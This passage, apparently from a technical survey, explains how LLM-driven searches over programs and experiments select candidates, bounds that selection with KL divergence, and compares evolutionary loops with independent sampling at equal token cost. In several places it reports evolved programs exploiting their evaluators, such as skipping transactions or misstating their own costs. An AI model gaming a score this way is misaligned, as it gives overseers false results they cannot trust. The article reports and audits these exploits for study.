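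The random draw in step 3 is Thompson sampling. An option with little evidence has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest value even when its expected score is lower than another option's. As scores accumulate on a branch, its distribution narrows, so a branch whose refinements consistently score poorly is rarely chosen again. One version of the method starts by assuming that scores average about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, give or take 0.2. This assumption matters mostly in the first few steps.

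Misaki and colleagues compared three versions of the method with simpler strategies, giving each 128 calls to GPT-4o per problem. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, the three versions solved 40.2% to 40.6%, repeated independent sampling solved 37.9%, and refining a single line of solutions solved 30.1%. The search used only each problem's public tests, but a solution counted only if it also passed the hidden ones, so these percentages measure correctness more closely than the score that guided the search.

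On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, repeated sampling scored highest at 15.0%, compared with 12.3% to 14.0% for the adaptive versions and 8.7% for the single line of refinements. Repeated sampling also scored highest there with DeepSeek-V3, so the abstract's claim that the new method "consistently outperforms" it is too strong, at least for this budget. Repeated sampling probably did better because a refinement starts from its parent's guess at the rule behind the puzzle, and a wrong guess is worse than none.

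Results from three Kaggle competitions give small-scale support for the same conclusion. Refining a single line of solutions beat repeated sampling at predicting properties of materials, but lost to it at predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed. The adaptive method was within 0.001 of the better strategy on the first task, matched it on the second, and was clearly the best on the third, identifying authors. Its main advantage may be that users don't have to know beforehand which strategy suits their task.

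### The AI Scientist-v2: stages, and a model that picks the winner

An agent that has to produce a whole research paper lacks a single number to maximise. The AI Scientist-v2, which comes from the company Sakana AI and academic collaborators, therefore lets a language model judge which experiment is best. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, divide the work into four stages, each with its own tree search:

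- Preliminary investigation ends when a basic prototype runs.
- Hyperparameter tuning adjusts settings such as the learning rate. It ends when training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets.
- The research agenda tests the main idea until the budget runs out.
- Ablation studies remove or vary parts of the method to find out which of them matter, again until the budget runs out.

The first stage allows up to 21 nodes and each of the others up to 12, with a limit of one hour per experiment. The system expands several nodes at once. With a preset probability, it picks a crashed experiment and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model chooses which working experiment to refine, considering its metrics, how training went and the quality of its plots. A second model, which can read images, inspects the plots. If it finds a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system marks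 the whole experiment as buggy, so even the most accurate classifier in the tree can't be chosen for refinement until a later node fixes its plot.

At the end of each stage, a model picks one node to become the root of the next stage, and the search abandons the rest. Everything in the final paper has passed through three of these selections, as well as the choices within each stage. The system also repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. The repeats make the published numbers more trustworthy, but they come after the choice, so they do little to stop a lucky experiment from being chosen.

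*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026), the project's later account, describes much the same tree search with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiments, OpenAI's o3 criticises the code and GPT-4o guides the choice of nodes. The paper adds that the choice is limited to leaf nodes, those without children. Read literally, this excludes a good experiment if every attempt to refine it made it worse, whereas AIDE would go back to it.

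Lu and colleagues found that papers improved as the tree grew towards 30 nodes, but their average score stayed between roughly 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale. The scores came from an automated reviewer built on o4-mini, which marks finished papers and plays no part in the tree search. It agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another, with a balanced accuracy of 66% on papers from 2025. But it is much more lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The comparable human figure, from a different conference, is 17%.

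### What the workshop submissions achieved

The team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

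People did much of the selecting. The system proposed about forty ideas in two batches, and the team picked three. The team then ran the whole search several times for each idea, read the resulting manuscripts, and chose the best one from each set. Nobody edited the code or the text. Still, one acceptance out of three is not a success rate for the system, and Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know only whether it could produce at least one acceptable paper.

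The accepted paper tested a way to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it didn't work. When the team read the code, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which could seriously undermine the results. They also found a caption that misdescribed a graph. Neither of the two reviews they were allowed to print mentions the overlap. Reviewers mostly judge the written paper, where a flaw in the data split is easy to miss. The model that chose between nodes used the code's results and plots, and it did not screen out the flaw either.

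### Experiment loops that run overnight

The AI Scientist-v2 may take up to 15 hours on a paper. Other loops narrow the task to make the score simple again. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes AutoResearch, which edits a single training script and limits each training run to five minutes. It tries to lower the validation bits per byte, the average number of bits a language model needs to encode each byte of unseen text.

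A loop that runs five-minute experiments one after another can complete at most 96 in an eight-hour night. If it keeps only the changes that improve the score, the script in the morning is the result of up to 96 comparisons, and its line of descent has one step for each change kept. Because each run lasts only five minutes, the loop will keep a change that speeds up the first five minutes of training even if it makes a week of training worse.

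Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that AutoResearch works because it has a bounded domain, quick evaluation and an automatic objective, and that most academic research has none of these. The value of a theoretical result, for example, may become clear only years later. Their system, pAI/MSc, therefore has no overall score to maximise. It relies on required intermediate documents, agents that criticise one another's work, and a few human decisions.

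### The tree compared with an evolving population

| System | What a new candidate builds on | What competes to be the parent | How the system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | One parent, plus a summary of earlier attempts | All working experiments in the tree | Highest score |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | One parent, within a stage that began from one node | Working experiments in the current stage | A language model's judgement |
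| Adaptive branching | A chain of ancestors, or only the task | Existing branches and a fresh draw | Random draw based on past scores |
| FunSearch | Two programs from the same island | Clusters of programs on that island | Random draw that favours high scores |

A tree makes inheritance easy to trace, since every experiment has one parent and, in AIDE, differs from it by one change. But it offers no direct way to combine good ideas from separate branches. If one branch finds a better way to prepare the data and another finds a better network, AIDE can combine them only if the summary mentions the idea and the model uses it. FunSearch avoids this problem by putting two programs in each prompt. Population-based searches can also return to weaker candidates, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code.

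A tree has fewer candidates than the thousands of programs on a FunSearch island, so each choice selects less strongly. But the scores are usually noisier, because an experiment's score depends on random initialisation and on which examples are in the validation set, whereas the size of a cap set is exact. If ten experiments are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. As in Hill Sampling, later experiments must then beat that lucky score, and a child that is truly one point better would usually fall short. Finding that out would also take an hour of computing. Choosing leaders by validation score also worsens results on test data, an effect researchers have measured on MLE-bench.

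The systems differ most in how much they leave to a model's judgement. FunSearch doesn't use a model's judgement at all, while The AI Scientist-v2 relies on it for nearly every choice between working experiments. A model can notice that a high score comes from a broken experiment, which no fixed rule would, but it can also prefer an experiment for its tidy plots. AIDE resembles FunSearch in that its rule only compares numbers, but the language model still influences those numbers because it also chooses, in the script it writes, how to split the data into training and validation sets. Two nodes can therefore be scored on different splits, and a careless split can raise a score without improving the classifier.

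## Why selection over many generations can exceed log n

The effects of repeated choices are hard to add up. The ten-step AIDE run chose by score six times, but multiplying the pool sizes did not give an equivalent number of independent draws. KL divergence can be used to add up these effects, provided one keeps track of which distributions it compares. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under one distribution and its probability under a second, taken over outputs drawn from the first. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and log 10, or about 2.3 nats, if every output that survives selection becomes ten times as probable as before.

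### One choice among n draws

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that no two candidates tie. Give each candidate a rank u, the fraction of the model's own candidates that would score lower. The ranks of ordinary draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. The divergence between best-of-n and the unselected model then follows in three steps:

1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n × u^(n−1).
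2. An ordinary draw has density 1 at every rank, so choosing the best multiplies the probability of a candidate at rank u by n × u^(n−1). With n = 10, a candidate at the very top becomes ten times as probable, and one in the middle becomes about fifty times less probable.
3. The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Averaged over winners, log u equals −1/n.

Putting these together gives

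KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.4 nats for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. After that, each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 nats.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derive the same formula in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They also show that the output of best-of-n beats a single fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), and that no other way of favouring high scores could raise this probability by a full percentage point without diverging further from the original model.

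The weakness of best-of-n is the number of draws it needs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) considers outputs of m tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time) and allows a divergence of δ nats per token. Best-of-n then needs e^(mδ) draws, which grows exponentially with m.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound, though earlier papers on language models had often treated it as exact. Their simplest example is a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Any number of draws can at most double the probability of the good output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at a hundred draws and keeps rising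 as draws are added.

The formula can overestimate the KL divergence but never underestimate it. If we attach a random number to every draw and use it to break ties, the pairs of output and number never tie, so the formula is exact for them. Ignoring the numbers afterwards discards information, which never increases KL divergence.

The overshoot is small when the model rarely repeats an output. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A model seldom writes the same long program twice, so the formula is probably close for most searches. It could be well off for a function of two or three lines that the model writes almost the same way every time.

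### Adding generations

Suppose the search now runs for T generations. In each one, the model writes m independent edits of the current parent, and the highest-scoring edit becomes the next parent. The natural comparison is a chain with the same starting program, model and kind of prompt that makes one edit per generation and always accepts it. Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of this type with 300 accepted edits each.

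The chain rule for KL divergence makes the sum simple. The divergence between two distributions over whole paths equals the sum of the average divergences at each step, given everything that happened earlier. Once the parent is fixed, a step of the search is just a best-of-m, so the formula for one choice limits it. For the whole path, therefore,

path divergence ≤ T × (log m − (m − 1)/m).

Because the final program is one part of the path, the divergence between the final programs of the selected and unselected chains is no larger than the divergence between their full paths.

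The ceiling rises with the logarithm of the number of draws when there is one large choice, but when choices of a fixed size are repeated, it rises in proportion to the number of generations and therefore to the total number of draws. The same reasoning applies within a single output when blockwise best-of-n picks the best of several continuations after each stretch of text instead of waiting for the end. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to this method and note that it generally offers a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many draws.

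Many searches, including Hill Sampling, also let the parent survive. A chain that accepts every edit would hardly ever leave a program unchanged, so comparing Hill Sampling with it would give a very large and uninformative divergence. A fairer comparison is a chain that picks at random from the same m + 1 options, the parent and its m edits. Each option then has probability 1/(m + 1), and picking by score can raise that to at most 1, so the divergence is at most log(m + 1) per generation.

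The deduction of nearly one nat no longer applies, because the incumbent is not a fresh draw like the others. When the incumbent outscores almost every edit, the search keeps it almost every time, while the random chain would keep it with probability 1/(m + 1). The divergence in such a generation is very close to log(m + 1), even though the search has found nothing new.

A similar count works for trees and archives, since choosing one of K stored programs by any rule is at most log K nats away from choosing one at random. In the ten-step AIDE tree, the pools for the six choices held 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 working experiments. The ceiling is the logarithm of their product, 20,160, or 9.9 nats, compared with 1.4 nats for a best-of-ten. However, the tree's ceiling applies to the distance from the same tree with its parents and final result picked at random, not from a single draft.

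### What 7,168 draws allow

Beck and colleagues found their best circle packing in the fourteenth round of Hill Sampling, with 512 edits per round. The search had drawn 7,168 edits by the end of that round, and it could have divided them into rounds differently.

| Division of 7,168 draws | Ceiling if the best new edit always replaces the parent | Ceiling if the incumbent can stay |
|---|---|---|
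| 1 round of 7,168 | 7.9 nats | 8.9 nats |
| 14 rounds of 512 | 73 nats | 87 nats |
| 112 rounds of 64 | 356 nats | 468 nats |
| 896 rounds of 8 | 1,079 nats | 1,969 nats |

Hill Sampling can keep its incumbent, so the last column applies to it. The middle column is easier to compare with the usual best-of-n formula.

These ceilings are upper limits and do not show how much the search gained. A single best-of-n would need about 2 × 10^32 independent draws to reach 73 nats, and there is no reason to think that fourteen rounds of Hill Sampling found what that many draws would have found. The rows also have different starting points. The 7.9 nats are measured from one unselected edit, and the 73 nats from fourteen unselected edits in a row, which may already reach programs that a single edit would not.

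A higher ceiling does not necessarily make a search better. Beck and colleagues set their record with rounds of 512 edits, although rounds of 64 have a ceiling about five times as high. This may be partly because improvements become rare as the search progresses, and small rounds help most when improvements are common. If one edit in 2,000 beat the incumbent, an average of 3.2 of the 14 large rounds would contain an improvement, compared with 3.5 of the 112 small ones, so using small rounds would gain almost nothing. If one edit in ten were an improvement, nearly every round of either size would contain one, and the search with small rounds could build on about eight times as many.

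### Path divergence, rarity and progress

People who say that a search applied "more optimisation" may have any of three quantities in mind:

- Path divergence is the distance between the sequence of programs and what the same editing chain would produce without selection.
- Rarity describes how seldom independent sampling would reach the final score. If one draw in a million scores as high, the rarity is the logarithm of a million, or 13.8 nats.
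- Progress is how much closer the final program comes to the goal.

In best-of-n sampling, path divergence and rarity are nearly the same. For 7,168 draws, the divergence is 7.9 nats and the average rarity of the winning score is 9.5 nats. In a loop of repeated selection, either can be large while the other is small.

The problem about sets of integers from the Hill Sampling experiments is an example of high divergence with modest rarity. A run had 75 rounds of 512 edits, for a ceiling of about 470 nats, and its best result came in the second round. Repeated sampling, which only edited the original program, reached the same top score in at least one of its three runs. Those runs together made about 115,000 draws, so the score was probably not much rarer than one in 100,000, or about 12 nats. Most of the selection in the later rounds must have gone into keeping the best program already found,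 which no later edit beat.

Repeated editing can also produce a program with high rarity without any selection. Suppose that a model improves a program five times in succession, and the system accepts every edit regardless of its score. The result might be something the model would almost never write in one attempt, so its rarity would be high, but its path divergence would be exactly zero because nothing was selected. The formula also leaves out the influence of scores that appear as text in the prompt, since the comparison chain receives the same kind of prompt. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) describes an experiment that separately varies whether a new program inherits from a parent and whether the model sees feedback.

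Neither of the other quantities determines progress. The record packing's sum of radii exceeds the best earlier published result by about eight billionths. Such a result could be extremely rare under independent sampling, and it is a real advance for someone collecting records, but it would make no difference to someone packing pipes. When the score is only a proxy for the goal, a rarer score can even come with less progress.

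KL divergence also doesn't show which features of an output have changed. Gui and colleagues point out that models with the same divergence from the original can behave very differently. In their experiments, the length of answers varied considerably between trained models, but the estimated divergence did not reflect this.

### How small steps make a rare result cheap

A high upper bound allows a loop to outperform best-of-n. Multilevel splitting, a method for simulating rare events, shows how a loop can do so.

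A physicist wants to know how often a neutron passes through a thick shield. If one in a million gets through, a direct simulation needs about a million neutrons to see one success. Multilevel splitting divides the shield into six layers. When a simulated neutron reaches the end of a layer, the program saves its position and speed and launches new neutrons from that state. If one neutron in ten crosses each layer, it takes ten launches on average to get one across each layer, so getting one through all six takes an average of 60 launches instead of a million.

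L steps that each succeed with probability p take about L/p draws with splitting and (1/p)^L without it. Splitting saves so many draws because the simulation doesn't have to restart from the surface of the shield when a neutron fails in the fifth layer.

In a program search, the saved neutron corresponds to the parent program, the layers to levels of the score, and a launch to an edit. Each success with a one-in-ten chance amounts to log 10, or 2.3 nats, of selection, so six successes amount to 13.8 nats, which is exactly the rarity of a one-in-a-million event. Path divergence and rarity agree for neutrons because a relaunched neutron behaves just as an ordinary neutron would from that point on. But editing a finished program is a different process from writing one from scratch, so multiplying the success rates of successive generations doesn't give the rarity of the final program under independent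 sampling.

The saving depends on three conditions: intermediate levels exist, the score distinguishes them, and a better parent is more likely to produce a better child. The following figures show how the expected number of draws changes when one condition weakens or fails. They are for a search that keeps its best program and stops drawing at a level as soon as one edit succeeds.

| Situation | Expected draws |
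|---|---|
| Six steps, each with probability 0.1 | 60 |
| Two neighbouring steps have to happen in the same edit | 140 |
| Each earlier improvement survives an edit only half the time | 630 |
| The score rises only at the third and sixth levels | 2,000 |
| The model ignores the parent and starts from scratch | 1,000,000 |

When a level is missing, the search has to cross a wider gap in one step. In the second row, the double step takes 100 draws, while the four ordinary steps together take 40. Some problems have no intermediate levels at all. Guessing a password is the usual example, because a guess with one wrong character is rejected just as a random one is, so the search has no way to identify partly correct guesses and build on them.

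In other problems the levels exist, but the evaluator does not distinguish them. AlphaEvolve's extra score for the fraction of successful starts and the distance-based score for touching cylinders both distinguish such levels. Noise in a score can obscure them again, or make a lucky program appear to have reached a level it has not.

The third row takes 630 draws because each new edit must also preserve all earlier improvements. The first step still takes ten draws, but the second takes 20, the third 40, and the sixth 320. If each earlier improvement survived only one edit in ten, which is no better than its chance of appearing in a fresh program, the total would be back at about a million. Small diffs like AlphaEvolve's probably keep the survival rate high.

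A parent can also have a high score but be a poor starting point for further improvement. The starting program in the sets problem searched among integers below 250, whereas the best known solutions are sparse sets whose largest members may be in the millions. Improving how that program searched would still have left it searching the wrong range. Beck and colleagues later ran a different model without the starting program and told it what good solutions look like. It reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score, up from about 95%. They changed the model, the hint and the starting code together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the original starting program.

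Scores can be useful even if no parent helps. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) shows that a search which only generates fresh programs, but can choose between several ways of generating them, includes the standard multi-armed bandit as a special case. The scores then show which way of generating works best, but they do not make successive draws from it any better.

All three conditions seem to hold at least in part for some real tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, found that evolution kept improving over a budget of 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the initial draws.

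### The breeder's equation

The splitting example treats progress as a series of steps, each either achieved or not. When scores improve gradually, an equation from animal and plant breeding is easier to apply:

gain per generation = selection intensity × heritability × spread

Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen parent scores above the average score. Heritability here is the fraction of the parent's advantage that shows up in its children's average score. If a parent scores ten points above the average candidate and its children average four points higher than the children of an average parent would, heritability is 0.4.

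Selection intensity grows slowly with the number of draws. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, the best of 512 about 3.0, and the best of 7,168 about 3.8. With a standard deviation of one point and a heritability of one half, a single best-of-7,168 selection gains 3.8 points. If the same number of draws is split into 14 rounds of 512, each round raises the next generation's average by about 1.5 points, and the final winner ends up about 23 points above the average of the first edits. With 112 rounds of 64, it would end up about 132 points above.

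If heritability is zero, selecting over many rounds has no advantage. Every round draws from the same distribution, so a search that keeps its best program ends up with the best of 7,168 draws, a gain of 3.8 points. The ceilings on path divergence stay the same.

A gain of 132 points is unrealistic in practice because heritability and spread do not stay constant. Selection reduces spread. When a single winner becomes the parent of the whole next generation, the differences among the losers are lost, and any new differences have to come from the model's edits. John Baez states the principle precisely in *information geometry 16*. For a population of replicators, the square of the rate at which the population gains information equals the variance of its fitness, so the rate is zero when all the replicators are equally fit.

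The kind of variation matters as much as the amount. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) discusses Lande's equation, which extends the breeder's equation to several traits. The change in the average traits equals the matrix of their variances and covariances multiplied by the slope of log fitness. A trait that does not vary will not change, however much selection favours it. If a model's edits to a packing program only alter numerical constants, selection can tune the constants but cannot produce a different packing method. Gurkan and colleagues observed repetitive edits, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

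Biologists have asked how much information selection can add to a genome in each generation, and their answers depend largely on the source of variation. MacKay discusses the question in "Why have Sex?", a chapter of *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, quotes the abstract of an earlier MacKay paper, which gives a gain of up to roughly one bit (0.69 nats) per generation when variation comes from mutation alone. With recombination, where offspring mix the genes of two parents, the gain can be of the order of the square root of the genome's size in bits. The review *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports the same contrast.

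The breeder's equation makes the square root plausible. If a genome has 10,000 independent sites, each equally likely to be good or bad, the number of good sites has a standard deviation of 50 across the population, half the square root of 10,000. Breeding only from the better half, a selection intensity of about 0.8, raises the average by about 40 good sites in one generation. Recombination then shuffles the sites and restores much of the spread. Without recombination, the descendants of the best genome mostly inherit the same combination, and further gains depend on new mutations.

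The biological limits are disputed. Worden's calculation, which allows for sexual reproduction, gives at most a few bits per generation, and for humans the two results differ by a factor of up to about 10,000. It is also doubtful how far the square root applies to programs. FunSearch's two-program prompts allow a kind of recombination, but the parts of a program depend on one another much more than the idealised sites do. On a problem about overlapping functions, Beck and colleagues got somewhat worse results when they showed the model several high-scoring programs together than when they showed it a single incumbent.

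Program search has a clear advantage over organisms because a database copies programs perfectly. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation, and that most selection goes into repairing copying errors instead of spreading new improvements. A search that keeps its best program loses no progress, even during a hundred rounds of failed edits.

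Heritability tends to fall as the search proceeds, because luck in a score is not inherited and accounts for more of the difference between candidates once their true quality is similar. Edits also become riskier, since a crude program has many possible improvements and little to break, while almost any change to a highly tuned one will make it worse. The breeder's equation has no term for this general damage from edits, so it will usually overestimate progress late in a run.

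Drawing more candidates in each round cannot make up for much of the decline in heritability and spread. Going from 64 edits to 512 raises the selection intensity by only about 30%, though it takes eight times as many edits. If heritability and spread each fall by a fifth, their product drops by 36%, and a round of 512 edits then gains less than a round of 64 did before.

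## How much feedback adds over independent sampling

Only experiments can show how much a loop gains on a real task, and their results depend partly on what the experimenters count as an equal budget.

### What a candidate costs

Most comparisons give both methods the same number of candidates, so a loop that writes 8,000 programs is compared with 8,000 independent samples. Oved and colleagues argue in their October 2026 study that this favours the loop, because its candidates take more compute to produce. The stored programs in its prompts tend to grow during a run, and some systems make extra calls to the model to decide what to try next.

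The study uses logs of 600 runs with gpt-5-mini. OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve each made 40 runs of 200 candidates on each of five tasks, for comparison with the 8,000 independent samples per task. Two tasks are mathematical: packing circles in a square, and the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three come from computer systems: the transaction-ordering task described earlier; Cloudcast, which involves planning how to send data to many places cheaply; and PRISM, which involves scheduling work for servers that run language models.

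An evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, one evolved candidate used about as many tokens as six samples. Token use also differed among the three methods by up to 1.9 times on the same task, so even a comparison between two of these methods can give one nearly twice as many tokens as the other.

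A search that ignores cost can also spend its budget on the wrong lines of development. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a search with several lines that all improve the score at the same rate per step, but only one of them is cheap. A controller that uses only scores can't identify the cheap line. They prove that with ten lines and a tenfold difference in cost, such a controller achieves, in the worst case, at most about a fifth of the improvement possible within the budget.

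### Results at equal cost

With equal tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts as evolution. Oved and colleagues checked the leading programs from both approaches and discounted those that exploited the evaluator, one of which had given AdaEvolve a fivefold lead on transaction scheduling. After that, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and by 23% to 28% on three others, all of them Heilbronn. Sampling was 1% ahead on the remaining pair.

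The researchers attribute much of evolution's usual advantage to how people count the budget, but the audit and the choice of task appear to matter more in their figures. At equal numbers of candidates, evolution's average lead after the audit was about 9%, and 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5%. Switching to equal tokens reduced the average lead to 7%. Six times as many samples made little difference because the earlier ones had already found most of what sampling would find.

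The 7% may well be too low. The pool of samples ran out at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what a full set of forty runs used. The last doubling of samples had added nothing on circle packing and less than half a percent on PRISM and transaction scheduling, while evolution was still improving. Oved and colleagues therefore describe their margins as lower bounds. Sampling was still improving on Cloudcast, however, where the last doubling added 3.6%. The comparison also divides each of evolution's budgets among whatever number of runs turned out best, which nobody could have known beforehand.

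A gain of a few percent can matter to someone trying to set a record, even if someone who only needs a decent packing can ignore it. On circle packing, a 4% lead is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, roughly fifty times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record.

### The same tasks with other models

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with two other models. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, with both using the same number of tokens, and gives the range across the three search methods.

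| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23 to 1.28 | 1.17 to 1.26 | Not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 | Not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99 to 1.05 | Not tested | 1.53 to 1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 to 1.04 | Not tested | 1.15 to 1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | Not tested | 1.06 to 1.15 |

How much feedback adds depends on the model as well as the task. Using Haiku hardly changed the pattern on the two mathematical tasks, but with gemini-2.5-flash the average ratio across the three systems tasks was 1.30, compared with about 1.02 for gpt-5-mini. Evolution led by more than 5% in all nine gemini-2.5-flash pairs. The finding that evolution barely beats sampling on most tasks therefore applies to gpt-5-mini, and perhaps to models like it.

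### Simple baselines against ShinkaEvolve and AIDE

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two baselines, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, is shown a random selection of those that ran successfully, and then writes another batch. This repeats for a few generations. The method shows the model earlier programs but doesn't favour high-scoring ones until it picks the final winner.

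Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the sequential baseline did so on six. Higher scores are better on the four problems below.

| Problem | Independent sampling | Sequential baseline | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
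| Heilbronn | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its column is only for reference. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and mixed strong and cheap Gemini models, while the baselines used only the strongest, so its losses could partly be due to bad luck or weaker models. Still, feedback again helped on Heilbronn, though by 7% to 9%, far less than in the study by Oved and colleagues. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, independent samples were already fairly good.

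Results in other areas were mixed:

- On ten Kaggle competitions, the sequential baseline matched or beat AIDE on six and independent sampling on only two, so seeing earlier programs seems to have helped.
- On ten hard optimisation problems, with only 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.
- When the task was to design a series of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions, repeated tests found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling. A plain majority vote, designed by hand, did better than either.

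The sequential baseline's success suggests that some of the benefit of feedback comes from seeing working programs at all, whatever their scores. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. An AlphaEvolve-style search did about as well when the prompt hid the scores but still contained the best programs, and its performance collapsed when the prompt contained randomly chosen programs with their scores visible. The results may differ because the sequential baseline draws from the latest batch, so any improvements the model makes can carry over to the next one, while a random draw from the whole history keeps bringing back crude early programs.

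Changes to the set-up often mattered more than the choice of method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in three of three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in one of three with a minimal prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem where lower is better, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

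### Hill Sampling on three problems

Beck and colleagues compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, which edits the original program every time. They matched the methods by number of model outputs, not tokens. Both methods' prompts contain one program, however, so the difference in token use is probably much smaller than six to one. Each method had three runs per problem, and each problem had its own model.

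- On circle packing, with gpt-oss-20b, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores.
- On Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Hill Sampling found the best solution. The problem is to choose a function so that it overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. Repeated sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best.
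- On sums and differences of sets, with OLMo-3.1-32B, no method did significantly better than the others.

Because the model changed along with the problem, we can't tell from these results whether the sets problem or OLMo was responsible for the tie. Removing the initial program and hints made no difference to the best circle packing, but it badly hurt the results on the Erdős problem.

The researchers also tested whether using the scores to change the model's weights helps. Their method, evolution strategies, makes small random changes to the weights, scores programs from each altered model, and moves the weights towards the versions that did well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the maximum. A version that kept the random changes but never moved the weights produced a better top program, and ordinary sampling from the unaltered model did better still.

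This kind of training favours programs that score well reliably, whereas a search for a record needs only one exceptional program. The trained models' outputs also often became less varied. But when Beck and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to restore variety on the Erdős problem, the best scores did not improve significantly, so the loss of variety can't be the whole explanation.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

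A feedback budget can go into longer runs, which allow more rounds of improvement, or into more runs, which give more chances of a good start. In their September 2026 study, Oved and colleagues calculated the expected best score for every combination of up to 40 runs and up to 200 iterations, using the same three search methods and five tasks.

The best way to divide the budget between more runs and longer runs varied a great deal. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Even with the full budget, EvoX gained nothing on PRISM after 60 iterations. AdaEvolve did best on transaction scheduling with runs of 40 iterations, but this study kept programs that skipped transactions, so that figure probably reflects how early such a program appeared.

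The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run and first with forty, while OpenEvolve fell from second to last. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve scored highest with one run (0.0304, compared with 0.0296 for EvoX), but EvoX scored highest with forty (0.0352, compared with 0.0350 for AdaEvolve). A method whose runs vary widely can have a poor average and still produce the best result out of forty.

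These reversals are good evidence against ranking methods by a single run, but weaker evidence for the ranking from all forty runs, in which each method's score is that of its best run. In the Cloudcast reversal, an exploit may also account for part of EvoX's rise to first place, because the October audit found that EvoX's top program there misstated its own costs, and the two studies appear to share their runs.

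Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, used far more runs to address the problem of chance. They tested 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline always edits the best program so far, much like Hill Sampling, and they ran it 30 or 100 times per combination to measure how much its results vary. The study measures what more elaborate search designs add to simple feedback, but it can't show what feedback itself adds because it didn't test independent sampling.

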